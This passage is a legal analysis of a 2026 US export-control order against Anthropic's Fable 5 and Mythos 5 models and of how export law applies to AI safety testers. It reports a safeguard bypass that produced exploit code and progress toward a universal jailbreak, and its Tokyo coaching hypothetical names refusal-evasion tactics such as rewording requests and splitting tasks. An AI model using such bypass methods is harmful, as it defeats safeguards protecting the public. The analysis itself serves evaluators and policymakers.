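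Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

On June 26, after two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 U.S. institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He left Fable 5 restricted. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

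By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique that had alarmed officials, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

### The dispute over the risk

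Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

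The government and Anthropic described the bypass differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, in which the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and Anthropic refused a request to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

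That test is good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about how well the safeguards would have withstood further attempts. Anthropic said on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. But days earlier, the red team lead at the U.K. AI Security Institute had reported "substantial progress" toward one, according to The Stack.

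Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban.

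Part of the disagreement is about what should trigger a control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it simply because it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models matters only under the first approach. Hoefer thinks the second deserves more weight than critics give it, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. The second approach is also easier to administer, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do. But nearly every leading model would then qualify, and the government singled out one company.

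### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific transfers of any item subject to the EAR because of an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" end use or end users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order also covered citizens of Canada and the United Kingdom, which are not among those countries.

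The government could answer that diversion can start anywhere, since someone in Seoul or London can share an account with a Chinese agency much more easily than ship it a machine tool. This is a reasonable argument for a broad license requirement on customers abroad, but a poor one for including a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic employs and supervises in San Francisco. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

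The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorizes interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned whether the department had used the power properly. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked twelve questions, including whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also requested the evidence of military intelligence use, and asked whether rival models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

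Kessler testified that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the interagency review that license applications receive. That may answer the procedural question under section 744.22(b), which provides for such letters. It does not answer the lawmakers' objection under section 4817, because the process they cited was set by Congress rather than by BIS's usual practice.

Both provisions also require a controllable item and an export of it. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been controlling: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model. Control of the weights is the easiest to defend, because they are a file that someone can copy or inspect, and a foreign engineer who works with them directly probably receives technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. For almost everyone the order affected,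 its legality therefore depends on whether access alone counts as an export of a controllable item.

### Whether using a model is a release

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a user's prompt over the internet releases nothing about the model, because the user never sees its weights, architecture or source code. BIS has long treated cloud computing similarly. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letter.

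In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

The government's best reply is that a rival laboratory can distill a model by sending it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities even though no file is transferred. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this, which makes it awkward for the company to argue that access transfers no capabilities.

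The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the deemed export rule covers source code and excludes object code. The essay argues that if the possibility of laborious extraction does not make handing over object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model a release.

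The comparison works well for a foreign person in the United States but less well for one abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. A developer in Toronto would instead have to rely on the cloud computing opinions and argue that no part of the model left Anthropic's servers. Distillation requires a great many answers, so it is a better reason to restrict bulk querying than to stop a tester from asking 50 questions.

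Under the existing rules, ordinary use of a model is probably not a release. No court has decided the question, and BIS has not withdrawn its claim that such use is a release.

### Outputs and the published-software defense

Rozenshtein's theory that each answer can itself be technology would avoid the problem, since the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter did not identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone make or use.

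The CCL's cyber entries would also have covered less than officials wanted, because they do not control the attack programs that a model writes. Banning all foreign access on this theory makes sense only as a precaution, if the model's filters are too weak to block controlled answers. Whether they are that weak depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

Anthropic also had a possible defense in the EAR's exclusion for published software. The exclusion covers software offered through subscriptions open to all, and anyone could subscribe to Fable 5. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this a "plausible out". The defense is strongest as a reply to the government's theory that giving someone access to Fable 5 releases the model. Under that theory, Anthropic had released the model to the general public, which looks like publication. If access does not release the model, there was no export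 to license.

The government could respond that material is published only if recipients are free to pass it on, and subscribers cannot pass on a model they never possess. It could also say that the public received a service while the weights stayed secret. Both points are sound, but they make it harder for the government to argue that the same service exports the model. The publication defense would not have helped with Mythos 5, which was open only to selected partners.

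### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company and Anthropic customer, sued over the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. It makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and relied on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company wanted the judge to vacate the order and block its enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic is not a party to the suit.

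According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argues that Commerce exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, and also invokes the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The emergency powers statute bars controls on "informational materials", which Legion says include Fable 5. But Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such limit, so Legion's best claim is probably that he exceeded that Act.

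Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. A court could therefore find nothing left to decide, though Legion could argue that Commerce might impose the same restriction again. No report of a ruling or dismissal had appeared by early December 2026.

### The control on model weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights more conventionally, by adding them to the CCL. The Trump administration announced the rule's rescission in May 2025 and never enforced it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, so it was still there when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

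The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule published on November 19, formally removed it. The rule's own controls concern chips. Among other things, it requires a license to export advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. BIS thus restricted remote use of computers by requiring licenses for hardware exports, without having to claim that each use is an export.

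If BIS wants a general control on models, it could publish a temporary entry in the 0Y521 series, as Mayer Brown suggests. Developers would then at least know which technical thresholds concern the government. No later order restricting a particular model had become public by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because is-informed letters are private.

### Testers without a model

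The order did not change the status of test material. A British grader in San Francisco could still read an uncontrolled transcript from Fable 5, but would have needed a license to ask the model a follow-up question. Britain's membership in the Australia Group made no difference, because the license requirement came from the letter, not the Country Chart. An American tester in London would also have needed a license, since the order covered every destination.

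Under a similar order, having U.S. persons run the prompts might not be enough if a foreign specialist still wrote them. The letter restricted the models and did not mention their answers. But if using a model through an interface is a release, having an American colleague type the British grader's questions and pass back the answers looks much the same. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies about such indirect use, including internal tools that automatically send a foreign employee's requests to a restricted model. Many evaluators run their tests through software of this kind.

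In practice, the shutdown stopped outside testers of every nationality. The U.K. AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web. The June 26 letter then let foreign nationals who worked for approved American organizations use Mythos 5 again, but staff at the institute still could not unless Commerce had put the institute on the approved list.

The institute's access did not fully recover. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the institute for testing, although similar U.S. organizations had received it, according to a Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision, so it is unclear whether it resulted from the June order. The case shows that a foreign evaluator can lose access even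 when no known license requirement is in force.

Evaluators also have to consider the consequences of reporting their findings. Amazon's report on the bypass was a form of safety testing, and within days it led to the shutdown of the model it described. CAISI already tests leading models under agreements with the major labs, but Hoefer points out that the government has published no standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. A tester who reports a serious bypass therefore cannot predict whether the developer will fix it or the government will cut off access to the model, including the tester's own access.

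Labs can prepare by recording which testers are foreign persons and deciding in advance who could continue the work without them. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode so it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in President Trump's June 2 executive order. Under that process, developers may give the government a model up to 30 days before release. The AI Incident Reporting Act, as described by Rep. Lieu's office, would go further by requiring developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days.

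## Whether the testing itself can need a license

The June order controlled access to two models, but another part of the EAR restricts what Americans may do even if they export nothing and share no controlled information. The ITAR also restrict helping foreigners with weapons. Evaluators ask models how to make weapons and often teach foreign colleagues to do the same, so a test might break the law even if the lab never shows anyone a transcript.

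### What section 744.6 prohibits

eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the current text of 15 CFR 744.6, bars any "U.S. person" from giving "support" to certain weapons activities without a license from BIS. For chemical and biological weapons, these activities include design, development, production, operation and repair "in or by any country or destination worldwide". The prohibitions on nuclear explosives and missiles apply only to some countries. The section also covers whole plants outside the Australia Group that make chemical weapons precursors, and military intelligence work in countries such as China and Russia.

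The term "U.S. person" is broader here than in the deemed export rules. *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, notes that the term includes anyone in the United States, along with U.S. companies and their foreign branches. A British grader in San Francisco is therefore a foreign person when a colleague shows them a transcript, but a U.S. person when they help run the test.

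Support includes moving items between or within foreign countries, even items the EAR do not otherwise cover, and facilitating such a transfer. For evaluators, the important part of the definition is performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed activity, which counts as support even if no item is transferred.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted these activities in 1991. Until 2021, a person needed a license to perform a service they knew "will directly assist" weapons work. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) replaced that phrase with "will support", because the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department control activities that "may support" such work. BIS expected the whole rule, which made several other changes, to add no more than 40 license applications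 a year. That estimate suggests BIS did not think it was bringing a large new class of scientific work under control.

The EAR's broad definition of knowledge applies, so willful avoidance of the facts is no defense. Read literally, the word "may" would extend the rule to a person who knows only that a service might help someone build a weapon, which is true of teaching microbiology. But General Prohibition Seven, the EAR's summary of the same restriction, refers in the 2021 rule to services that a person knows "will support" weapons work. "Will support" is the more sensible standard, though BIS has left both phrases in place.

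Commentators disagree about whether the prohibition applies to work done entirely inside the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues think it does, while CSET lists wholly domestic activities that involve no foreign persons among those the export rules do not or could not cover. The text better supports Bloomfield and colleagues' reading, since "worldwide" ordinarily includes the United States and the statute requires licenses for these activities whether or not anyone exports anything. CSET's own example of a prohibited act is a U.S. person using an AI model to develop a biological weapon "anywhere in the world". The word "destination" gives some support to the narrower view, because it normally means a place someone sends goods to. A lab with only American staff should assume that the rule applies to it.

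### Whether eliciting a dangerous answer is support

Suppose a U.S. citizen on a safety team gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon. Read literally, the EAR could cover this test. "Development" includes design concepts, and a detailed enough answer looks like one. The tester obtained the answer as part of a job, so there is "employment". The definition of support does not depend on the person's motive, and since 2021 the help has not had to be direct. The tester also knows that the answer could be useful to a thief, because that is why the lab restricts access to it.

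This argument depends on counting a description of a weapon as weapons development. Development is a step toward production, so it implies that someone intends to produce something. In a test, a grader scores the answer and the lab stores it. If nobody is developing a weapon, the tester is not supporting weapons development. Possible theft does not change this unless the tester knows that a theft is likely, for instance because outsiders have already broken into the folder where the lab keeps its transcripts.

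Bloomfield and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument, that testing an AI system is "fundamentally different" from developing a weapon and that good-faith efforts to prevent misuse should not count as assistance. Their conclusion is probably right, but section 744.6 contains no exception for good faith. A tester's good faith helps because it usually implies that no weapons program will receive the answers and that the tester has no reason to think one will.

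Purpose matters more under section 744.6 than under USML Category XIV. Category XIV controls the agent itself, while section 744.6 controls help with an activity, so its application depends on what that activity is. Good motives alone are not enough, because a sincere safety researcher who keeps working for a client after seeing clear signs of a weapons program is supporting that program.

The government's own conduct also suggests that ordinary testing is lawful. CAISI's testers and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, and it would be strange for Commerce to run tests that it considered illegal for everyone else. This is modest evidence, because one office's practice does not bind another and a prosecutor could distinguish government work from private work.

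If testing did count as support for chemical or biological weapons, no license exception would be available, and BIS would have to deny a license application if the support would make a "material contribution" to a weapon. To get a license, a lab would have to persuade BIS that its testing contributes nothing significant to weapons work, which is also its best argument that it doesn't need a license.

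### What BIS has said

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied the rule to AI, but not to safety testing. In May 2025, its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* warned that U.S. persons may need a license for services that could help train AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a U.S. arms embargo, if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement does not mention evaluation or red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

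By analogy, the statement is reassuring for a lab that tests its own models, because BIS tied the license requirement to a known harmful use. An American contractor that tests models for a Chinese developer faces more risk. Developers use test results to decide what to train next, so the contractor's work may well assist training. If the contractor learns that a Chinese military intelligence agency will use the model, even a test of harmless skills could need a license.

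BIS's position on published science is less clear. CSET maintains that the controls on U.S. persons apply even when all the underlying technology is published or comes from fundamental research. A later BIS proposal, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), described the opposite as the agency's "longstanding policy" and proposed adding that policy to the definition of support. As of August 2026, the regulation did not include this amendment. The current text expressly excludes published information and fundamental research only from a separate set of restrictions on advanced chips, which implies that the weapons prohibitions have no such exclusion.

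An agency's account of its own policy deserves more weight than an outside analysis, and a lab accused of supporting weapons work through published science would certainly quote it. But if BIS applied the policy without limit, an American could coach a foreign weapons program using only published science, which would be an odd result. CSET's reading avoids that. CSET also argues that the controls raise no prior restraint problem because they regulate conduct rather than information, but this is less convincing when the conduct consists entirely of giving advice.

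The same 2024 proposal would have excluded activities conducted for the U.S. government or in connection with its programs. Without that change, a contractor that tests a model for a federal agency has no written exclusion from the chemical and biological prohibition. The existing exclusion for federal employees and some contractors covers support for military intelligence but not support for weapons.

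BIS can also notify a U.S. person that an activity needs a license because it "could involve" support. The requirement then applies regardless of what the person knows. In October 2022, BIS used this power to restrict Americans' work on advanced chip production in China. It could do the same for a particular kind of model testing without first deciding whether such testing is support.

### Defense services under the ITAR

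The ITAR regulate help that Americans give to foreign persons. eCFR's *Defense service* (section 120.32) covers assistance, including training, with activities such as the design, development, testing, use or destruction of a defense article. It also covers furnishing technical data to a foreign person and training foreign military forces. The definition applies wherever the help is given, so advising a foreign colleague in the same office can qualify.

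Assistance of the first kind must involve a defense article, and most coaching on evaluations does not. A general-purpose chatbot is not on the USML, so teaching a foreign colleague to test it is not assistance in testing a defense article. Advice about a natural pathogen listed only on the CCL is not such assistance either. Coaching is harder to classify when it covers a nerve agent or modified pathogen listed in Category XIV.

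If an American expert tells a foreign red-teamer why a model's proposed modification would fail and what would work instead, the expert has arguably helped design a defense article. The objection that nobody is designing anything is weaker here than under the EAR, because section 120.32 does not require knowledge of a weapons program and State has rejected purpose as a test for this category.

Technical data is itself a defense article, so a more aggressive argument is that helping a foreign person extract it from a model could be assistance in "producing" a defense article. This stretches a word that normally describes manufacturing, and in most cases DDTC would not need the argument, since it can treat the disclosure as an export.

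Testing that relies only on public sources may still need a license. Under 22 CFR § 124.1, a defense service requires DDTC's approval even if all the information behind it is in the public domain. Yet § 125.1 provides that public domain information "is not subject to the controls of this subchapter". The two provisions are consistent if the ITAR leave public information uncontrolled but regulate help in using it. An American can send a foreign colleague ten library articles about a listed agent, but showing the colleague how to combine them into a working design may be a defense service.

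Textbook science raises a similar problem, because the ITAR exclude commonly taught principles from the definition of technical data but not from the definition of a defense service. When the Department of State proposed a new definition of a defense service in 2024, it included such an exclusion only for new entries on military and intelligence assistance. An immunology lecture is still safe because it does not help anyone with a particular defense article, but applying general principles to such an article creates a risk.

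In the same proposal, State explained that "training" includes consulting and giving foreign persons the means to run the training themselves, as well as direct instruction. The proposed definition was not in the regulation as of June 2026, but State presented this point as a clarification of existing controls. An American who writes a coaching manual for a foreign institute's red team could therefore need approval, just like one who teaches the class.

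DDTC normally authorizes a defense service through a technical assistance agreement, which it must approve before the service begins. The agreement must name the defense article and describe the assistance specifically. This is harder for a red team than for a contractor who repairs a known type of radar, because the red team does not know in advance what the model will propose.

An activity does not need a BIS license under section 744.6 if another agency's licensing rules cover it. This includes activities that need DDTC's approval and those covered by the Department of Energy's rules on foreign nuclear assistance. A team should therefore consider the ITAR first.

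### Coaching a red-teamer in Tokyo

Suppose a U.S. lab pays an American virologist in Chicago to coach a Japanese red-teamer in Tokyo. They talk by video and share no documents.

In the first session, the participants discuss how to get past the model's refusals by rewording requests and splitting a task into smaller ones. The advice concerns a chatbot, so it is not a defense service. The virologist is performing a service under section 744.6 but knows of no weapons work it might help, so no BIS license is needed.

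The second session concerns a natural strain of a listed virus. The red-teamer reads out the model's instructions, and the virologist explains from unpublished laboratory experience why one step would fail. The strain is not on the USML, so this is still not a defense service, and the answer under section 744.6 is the same as before. But the explanation is an export, probably of technology under ECCN 1E001, even though no file was sent. Japan belongs to the Australia Group, so the export needs no license.

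In the third session, the model proposes a genetic change that would help one of Category XIV's twelve listed agents resist treatment. The virologist says the change would not work and suggests another. If the suggestion draws on unpublished technical data, it is a defense service and needs DDTC's approval. If every fact comes from journals in a public library, the facts are free to share, but the suggestion is arguably still assistance with a design. The lab should get approval before the session or tell the virologist to stop when the conversation turns to a modified agent. If DDTC decided that the advice was not a defense service, section 744.6 would apply again, and the need for a license would still depend on what the virologist knew about how the advice would be used.

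What the virologist knows can change during the work. The red-teamer might start asking about equipment for growing large batches, which has nothing to do with the test, and ask the virologist to keep these questions from the lab. A virologist who continues and avoids asking why could be treated as knowing the reason. Any further coaching, even advice as general as that in the first session, might then be unlawful support.

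If the red-teamer flew to Chicago for the sessions, the ITAR analysis would not change, but the virologist's explanation in the second session would become a deemed export to Japan. The red-teamer would also become a U.S. person under section 744.6 on arrival, personally bound by the ban on supporting weapons work.

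## Licenses, exemptions and proposals for a safe harbor

Once a team knows that a transcript is controlled, that no exclusion applies and that a foreign person needs to read it, it has to check whether the transfer needs authorization. Under the EAR, many transfers don't, and several kinds of authorization are available for those that do. Under the ITAR, the team will usually have to apply to DDTC and wait for a decision.

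### Authorizations under the EAR

Technology for producing most listed pathogens can go to nationals of Australia Group countries without a license. Bloomfield and colleagues think this may be enough for a lab whose foreign staff come mainly from those countries. Toxins such as ricin are an exception, so the lab should still write down the ECCN and its reasoning for each type of material.

For recipients outside the group, the most relevant license exception is GOV. Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as letting a lab share controlled technology with foreign government bodies and international organizations that cooperate with the United States or one of its allies to stop the spread of weapons or defend against biological attack. The recipient must use the technology for official, noncommercial purposes.

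Singapore, for example, is outside the Australia Group. If its health ministry were running a biodefense program with the U.S. government and wanted a set of transcripts for it, GOV might cover the transfer. It would not cover sending the same transcripts to a virologist at a private company in Singapore who grades them for a fee.

The official-use limit is harder to apply when a government institute tests a model before its developer sells it. The institute's assessment of the threat is official use, but the developer will use the same results to decide whether to release the model. If the developer also pays for the work, it looks more like a commercial service. A written agreement stating the government's purpose would help, but it would not settle whether the testing counts as official use.

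Most other transfers outside the group need a license from BIS. BIS can issue a multiyear license for repeated transfers to specified foreign parties, so a lab doesn't have to apply again for each transcript or model. The lab might name three regular graders and describe the technology by ECCN and type of organism. Such a license covers only what it describes. If it authorizes production technology for listed bacteria and the model starts explaining how to make a toxin, the graders have to stop reading. Someone still has to classify the transcripts before the graders see them.

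### Authorizations under the ITAR

A company generally has to register with DDTC before it can apply for authorization. If it will only share technical data, it applies for a license. If American experts will also advise a foreign institute on a listed agent, the company needs a technical assistance agreement, which can cover both the data and the advice. DDTC, like BIS, can approve transfers to named parties over several years.

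A lab cannot predict what a model will write, so its license application can describe the outer limit of what it wants to share, such as genetic changes that help any of Category XIV's twelve listed agents resist treatment. U.S. persons would then review all of the model's output before the lab shares it and withhold anything beyond that limit. A broad description saves work later but gives DDTC more reason to refuse the application or attach conditions.

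The United States has licensing exemptions for defense trade with Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, but Bloomfield and colleagues report that all of them leave out controlled information about biological agents. The Canadian exemption is older. Congress ordered the newest one after Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the AUKUS defense pact, and the State Department issued the final rule in December 2025. It lets approved users in the three countries exchange most defense articles without a license. According to Mondaq's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense and Sensitive Technology Trade*, the exemption depended on a finding that the two allies had export controls comparable to the American ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Trade with UK and Australia to Be Liberalized* notes that State's 2024 proposal already had a list of excluded technologies.

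The exclusion probably exists because an exemption removes official review of a transfer's purpose. Losing that review matters little when one allied contractor sends another a radar part. But the Biological Weapons Convention allows work on dangerous agents only for peaceful and protective purposes, and State can check the purpose when it reviews a license application. The exclusion therefore makes sense as a rule about weaponized agents, but its effect on evaluators is odd, because an American company can send a British one technical data on many conventional weapons more easily than a page of a safety test.

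Congress also ordered faster licensing for non-exempt exports to Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada. These include biological data, so faster licensing will probably help evaluators more than the exemption itself. It may not help a British citizen who works in San Francisco, because the law refers to exports to the three countries.

Section 125.4(b)(10) of the ITAR, which has no equivalent for AI companies, lets an American university disclose unclassified technical data without a license to a foreign person who is its full-time regular employee. The employee must live in the United States throughout the employment and must not be a national of a proscribed country such as China. The university must also tell the employee in writing not to pass the data to other foreign persons without approval. A French research scientist on a university's staff could qualify, but most graduate students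 could not, because they are not full-time employees.

### Waiting times and the evaluation cycle

The State Department currently works to a 60-day timeframe for ITAR license decisions, according to IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* (2026), and decided about 25,000 licenses in fiscal 2026. Under the EAR, the agencies must decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, not counting time the applicant takes to answer questions.

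| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| ITAR license, current timeframe | 60 days |
| ITAR license, State's proposed target | 50 days, where practicable |
| ITAR license for Australia, Canada or the UK, statutory target | 45 days, or 30 under a government-to-government agreement |
| EAR license, outer limit | 90 days, with pauses |
| AI evaluation before a release | A matter of weeks |

These are targets and limits, so an application may take more or less time. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, found that BIS processed applications more slowly on average than in the preceding four years, and cited staff turnover and a long government shutdown among the causes. The "month or more" that Bloomfield and colleagues give for both agencies may therefore be optimistic.

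Waiting for a license can take up most of the time between model releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 84 days after Mythos 5. If a lab had applied for an ITAR license on the day of the first release and received it 60 days later, it would have had 24 days before the second release to test the new model with the person it wanted to hire. If a lab applies only after it sees a worrying transcript, the license will usually come too late for that model.

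With a multiyear license, a lab waits once and can then test several models. A lab that knows who its foreign specialists are can apply well before the next model exists. The delay does the most harm when a test produces an unexpected result. For example, if the model shows unusual skill with an obscure pathogen, the best person to judge its answers may be a Brazilian researcher who isn't named on any license.

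### A technology control plan

A license specifies which people may receive which material. A technology control plan is a lab's set of internal rules for preventing access by anyone else, and it does not itself authorize any transfer. Universities, national laboratories and defense contractors already use such plans, and Just Security lists the elements an AI lab would need, including logging, staff screening, physical security and audits.

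**Marking.** The safest default is to treat every new transcript as controlled until someone has reviewed it. The evaluation software can save it to a restricted folder, where a U.S. person classifies it and records the ECCN or USML paragraph, the date and the reason. The label should go with any excerpt, because an engineer could otherwise paste controlled text into a slide deck without the warning.

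**Access groups.** Labs often give access by team or seniority, but export law looks at nationality and authorization. A biology team might need these groups:

| Group | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled and EAR99 material | Everyone on the project, after the usual end-use and sanctions checks |
| Most pathogen technology under 1E001 | U.S. persons, nationals of Australia Group countries, and anyone a BIS license names |
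| Ricin and saxitoxin technology under 1E001 | U.S. persons and anyone a BIS license names |
| ITAR technical data | U.S. persons and anyone DDTC has approved |

The model also needs an access group. A version without safeguards can produce text that belongs in any row of the table, so a foreign employee who is allowed to read only the first two kinds of material should not have unrestricted use of it. The lab could reserve the riskiest prompts for U.S. persons or put a filter between the employee and the model, which would have to work before the answer appears on the screen.

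The lab should record who opens each transcript. Just Security recommends logging all internal use of the models. Those logs will contain the same hazardous answers as the transcripts, so a foreign engineer who maintains the logging system may also need authorization.

The lab has to establish whether each person who will handle controlled material is a U.S. person. For anyone who is not, it needs their full history of citizenship and permanent residency, because the EAR and the ITAR consider different parts of it. Export screening does not establish that someone is trustworthy, so the lab should also vet both U.S. citizens and foreign nationals for the risk that they would misuse material such as an answer key.

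Graders should practice with situations where people forget they are exporting, such as sharing a screen on a video call, explaining a correction over lunch, or writing the right value in the margin. They also need to know whom to ask, and that they may stop a session without getting into trouble for the delay.

A reviewer from outside the team should periodically compare the access logs with the list of authorized people and remove anyone who has left. The reviewer should also reclassify a sample of the transcripts that the team marked as uncontrolled, because checking the logs alone would miss the more dangerous mistake of applying the wrong legal test to every file.

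### Penalties and disclosure

That mistake cost Applied Materials, a maker of chip manufacturing equipment, about $252 million in February 2026. According to Miller & Chevalier, its compliance staff misjudged whether equipment assembled in South Korea needed a license because they used a country-of-origin test that applies to imports and does not appear in the EAR. BIS imposed the statutory maximum penalty, twice the value of the transactions.

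For each EAR violation, BIS can seek a civil penalty of up to twice the transaction value or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. The government adjusts the fixed amount for inflation, and it now exceeds $370,000. The ITAR sets its maximum the same way, but its fixed amount is more than $1.2 million. A willful violation of either regime is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The agencies can also take away a company's right to export.

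A transcript usually has no price, so the fixed maximum penalty matters more to evaluators than the one based on a multiple of the transaction's value. If BIS counted each of 300 controlled transcripts as a separate violation, the maximum would be over $111 million. BIS is unlikely to seek that much for an honest mistake, but civil liability is strict, so the evaluator would still be liable.

Reporting a violation voluntarily can reduce the penalty. Two German subsidiaries of the engineering company Bosch made products that required U.S. licenses because of their link to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. BIS found that Bosch's small U.S. export compliance team lacked the expertise to handle a new rule. Bosch paid about $36 million in June 2026. The Justice Department declined to pursue criminal charges, citing the company's self-disclosure, cooperation and prompt corrective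 action. Many AI labs also have small export teams facing unfamiliar rules, so they risk similar violations.

Cadence Design Systems, a software company, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know that a customer was an alias of a Chinese military university, and that it kept exporting to a related company after its own lawyers had spotted the warning signs. A lab that discovers an unauthorized release should stop sharing the material at once, before it has worked out what to tell the government.

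Enforcement is likely to increase. BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026 and has requested $215 million more for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. None of the cases that Miller & Chevalier describe involved AI evaluation material.

### OpenAI's request

OpenAI wants the government to replace much of this licensing with advance permission. In its October 2025 submission to the White House science office, the company asked that BIS and DDTC either issue "general authorizations" for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work or confirm that companies do not need them (Lehane, 2025). The request covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work and "other sensitive domains". Its stated aim is to let companies test with vetted personnel without a lengthy approval process.

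A general authorization would accept that the material is controlled and permit the transfer anyway. Confirmation that no authorization is necessary would instead interpret the present rules, and for some transfers that interpretation would be wrong. DDTC could confirm that a test score is not technical data, but it would have to change the regulation to say the same about instructions for producing a modified agent on the USML.

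The request also has few conditions. For weapons tests, OpenAI mentions only that the personnel would be vetted, without stating who would vet them or what they could take away. In the next item on its list, which asks for immunity for tests on child sexual abuse, it offers strict containment and protocols cleared by the Justice Department or a similarly reputable body. These are short entries in a long policy submission, so the gaps may simply be due to brevity, but an agency would still have to fill them.

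### The safe harbor proposal

Bloomfield and colleagues offer a more detailed plan. Both agencies would first publish guidance confirming that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve national security and explaining which licenses, including multiyear ones, fit them. The agencies would also review evaluation-related applications faster and guarantee a response time. BIS would confirm that such testing needs no license under section 744.6, the rule on supporting weapons work.

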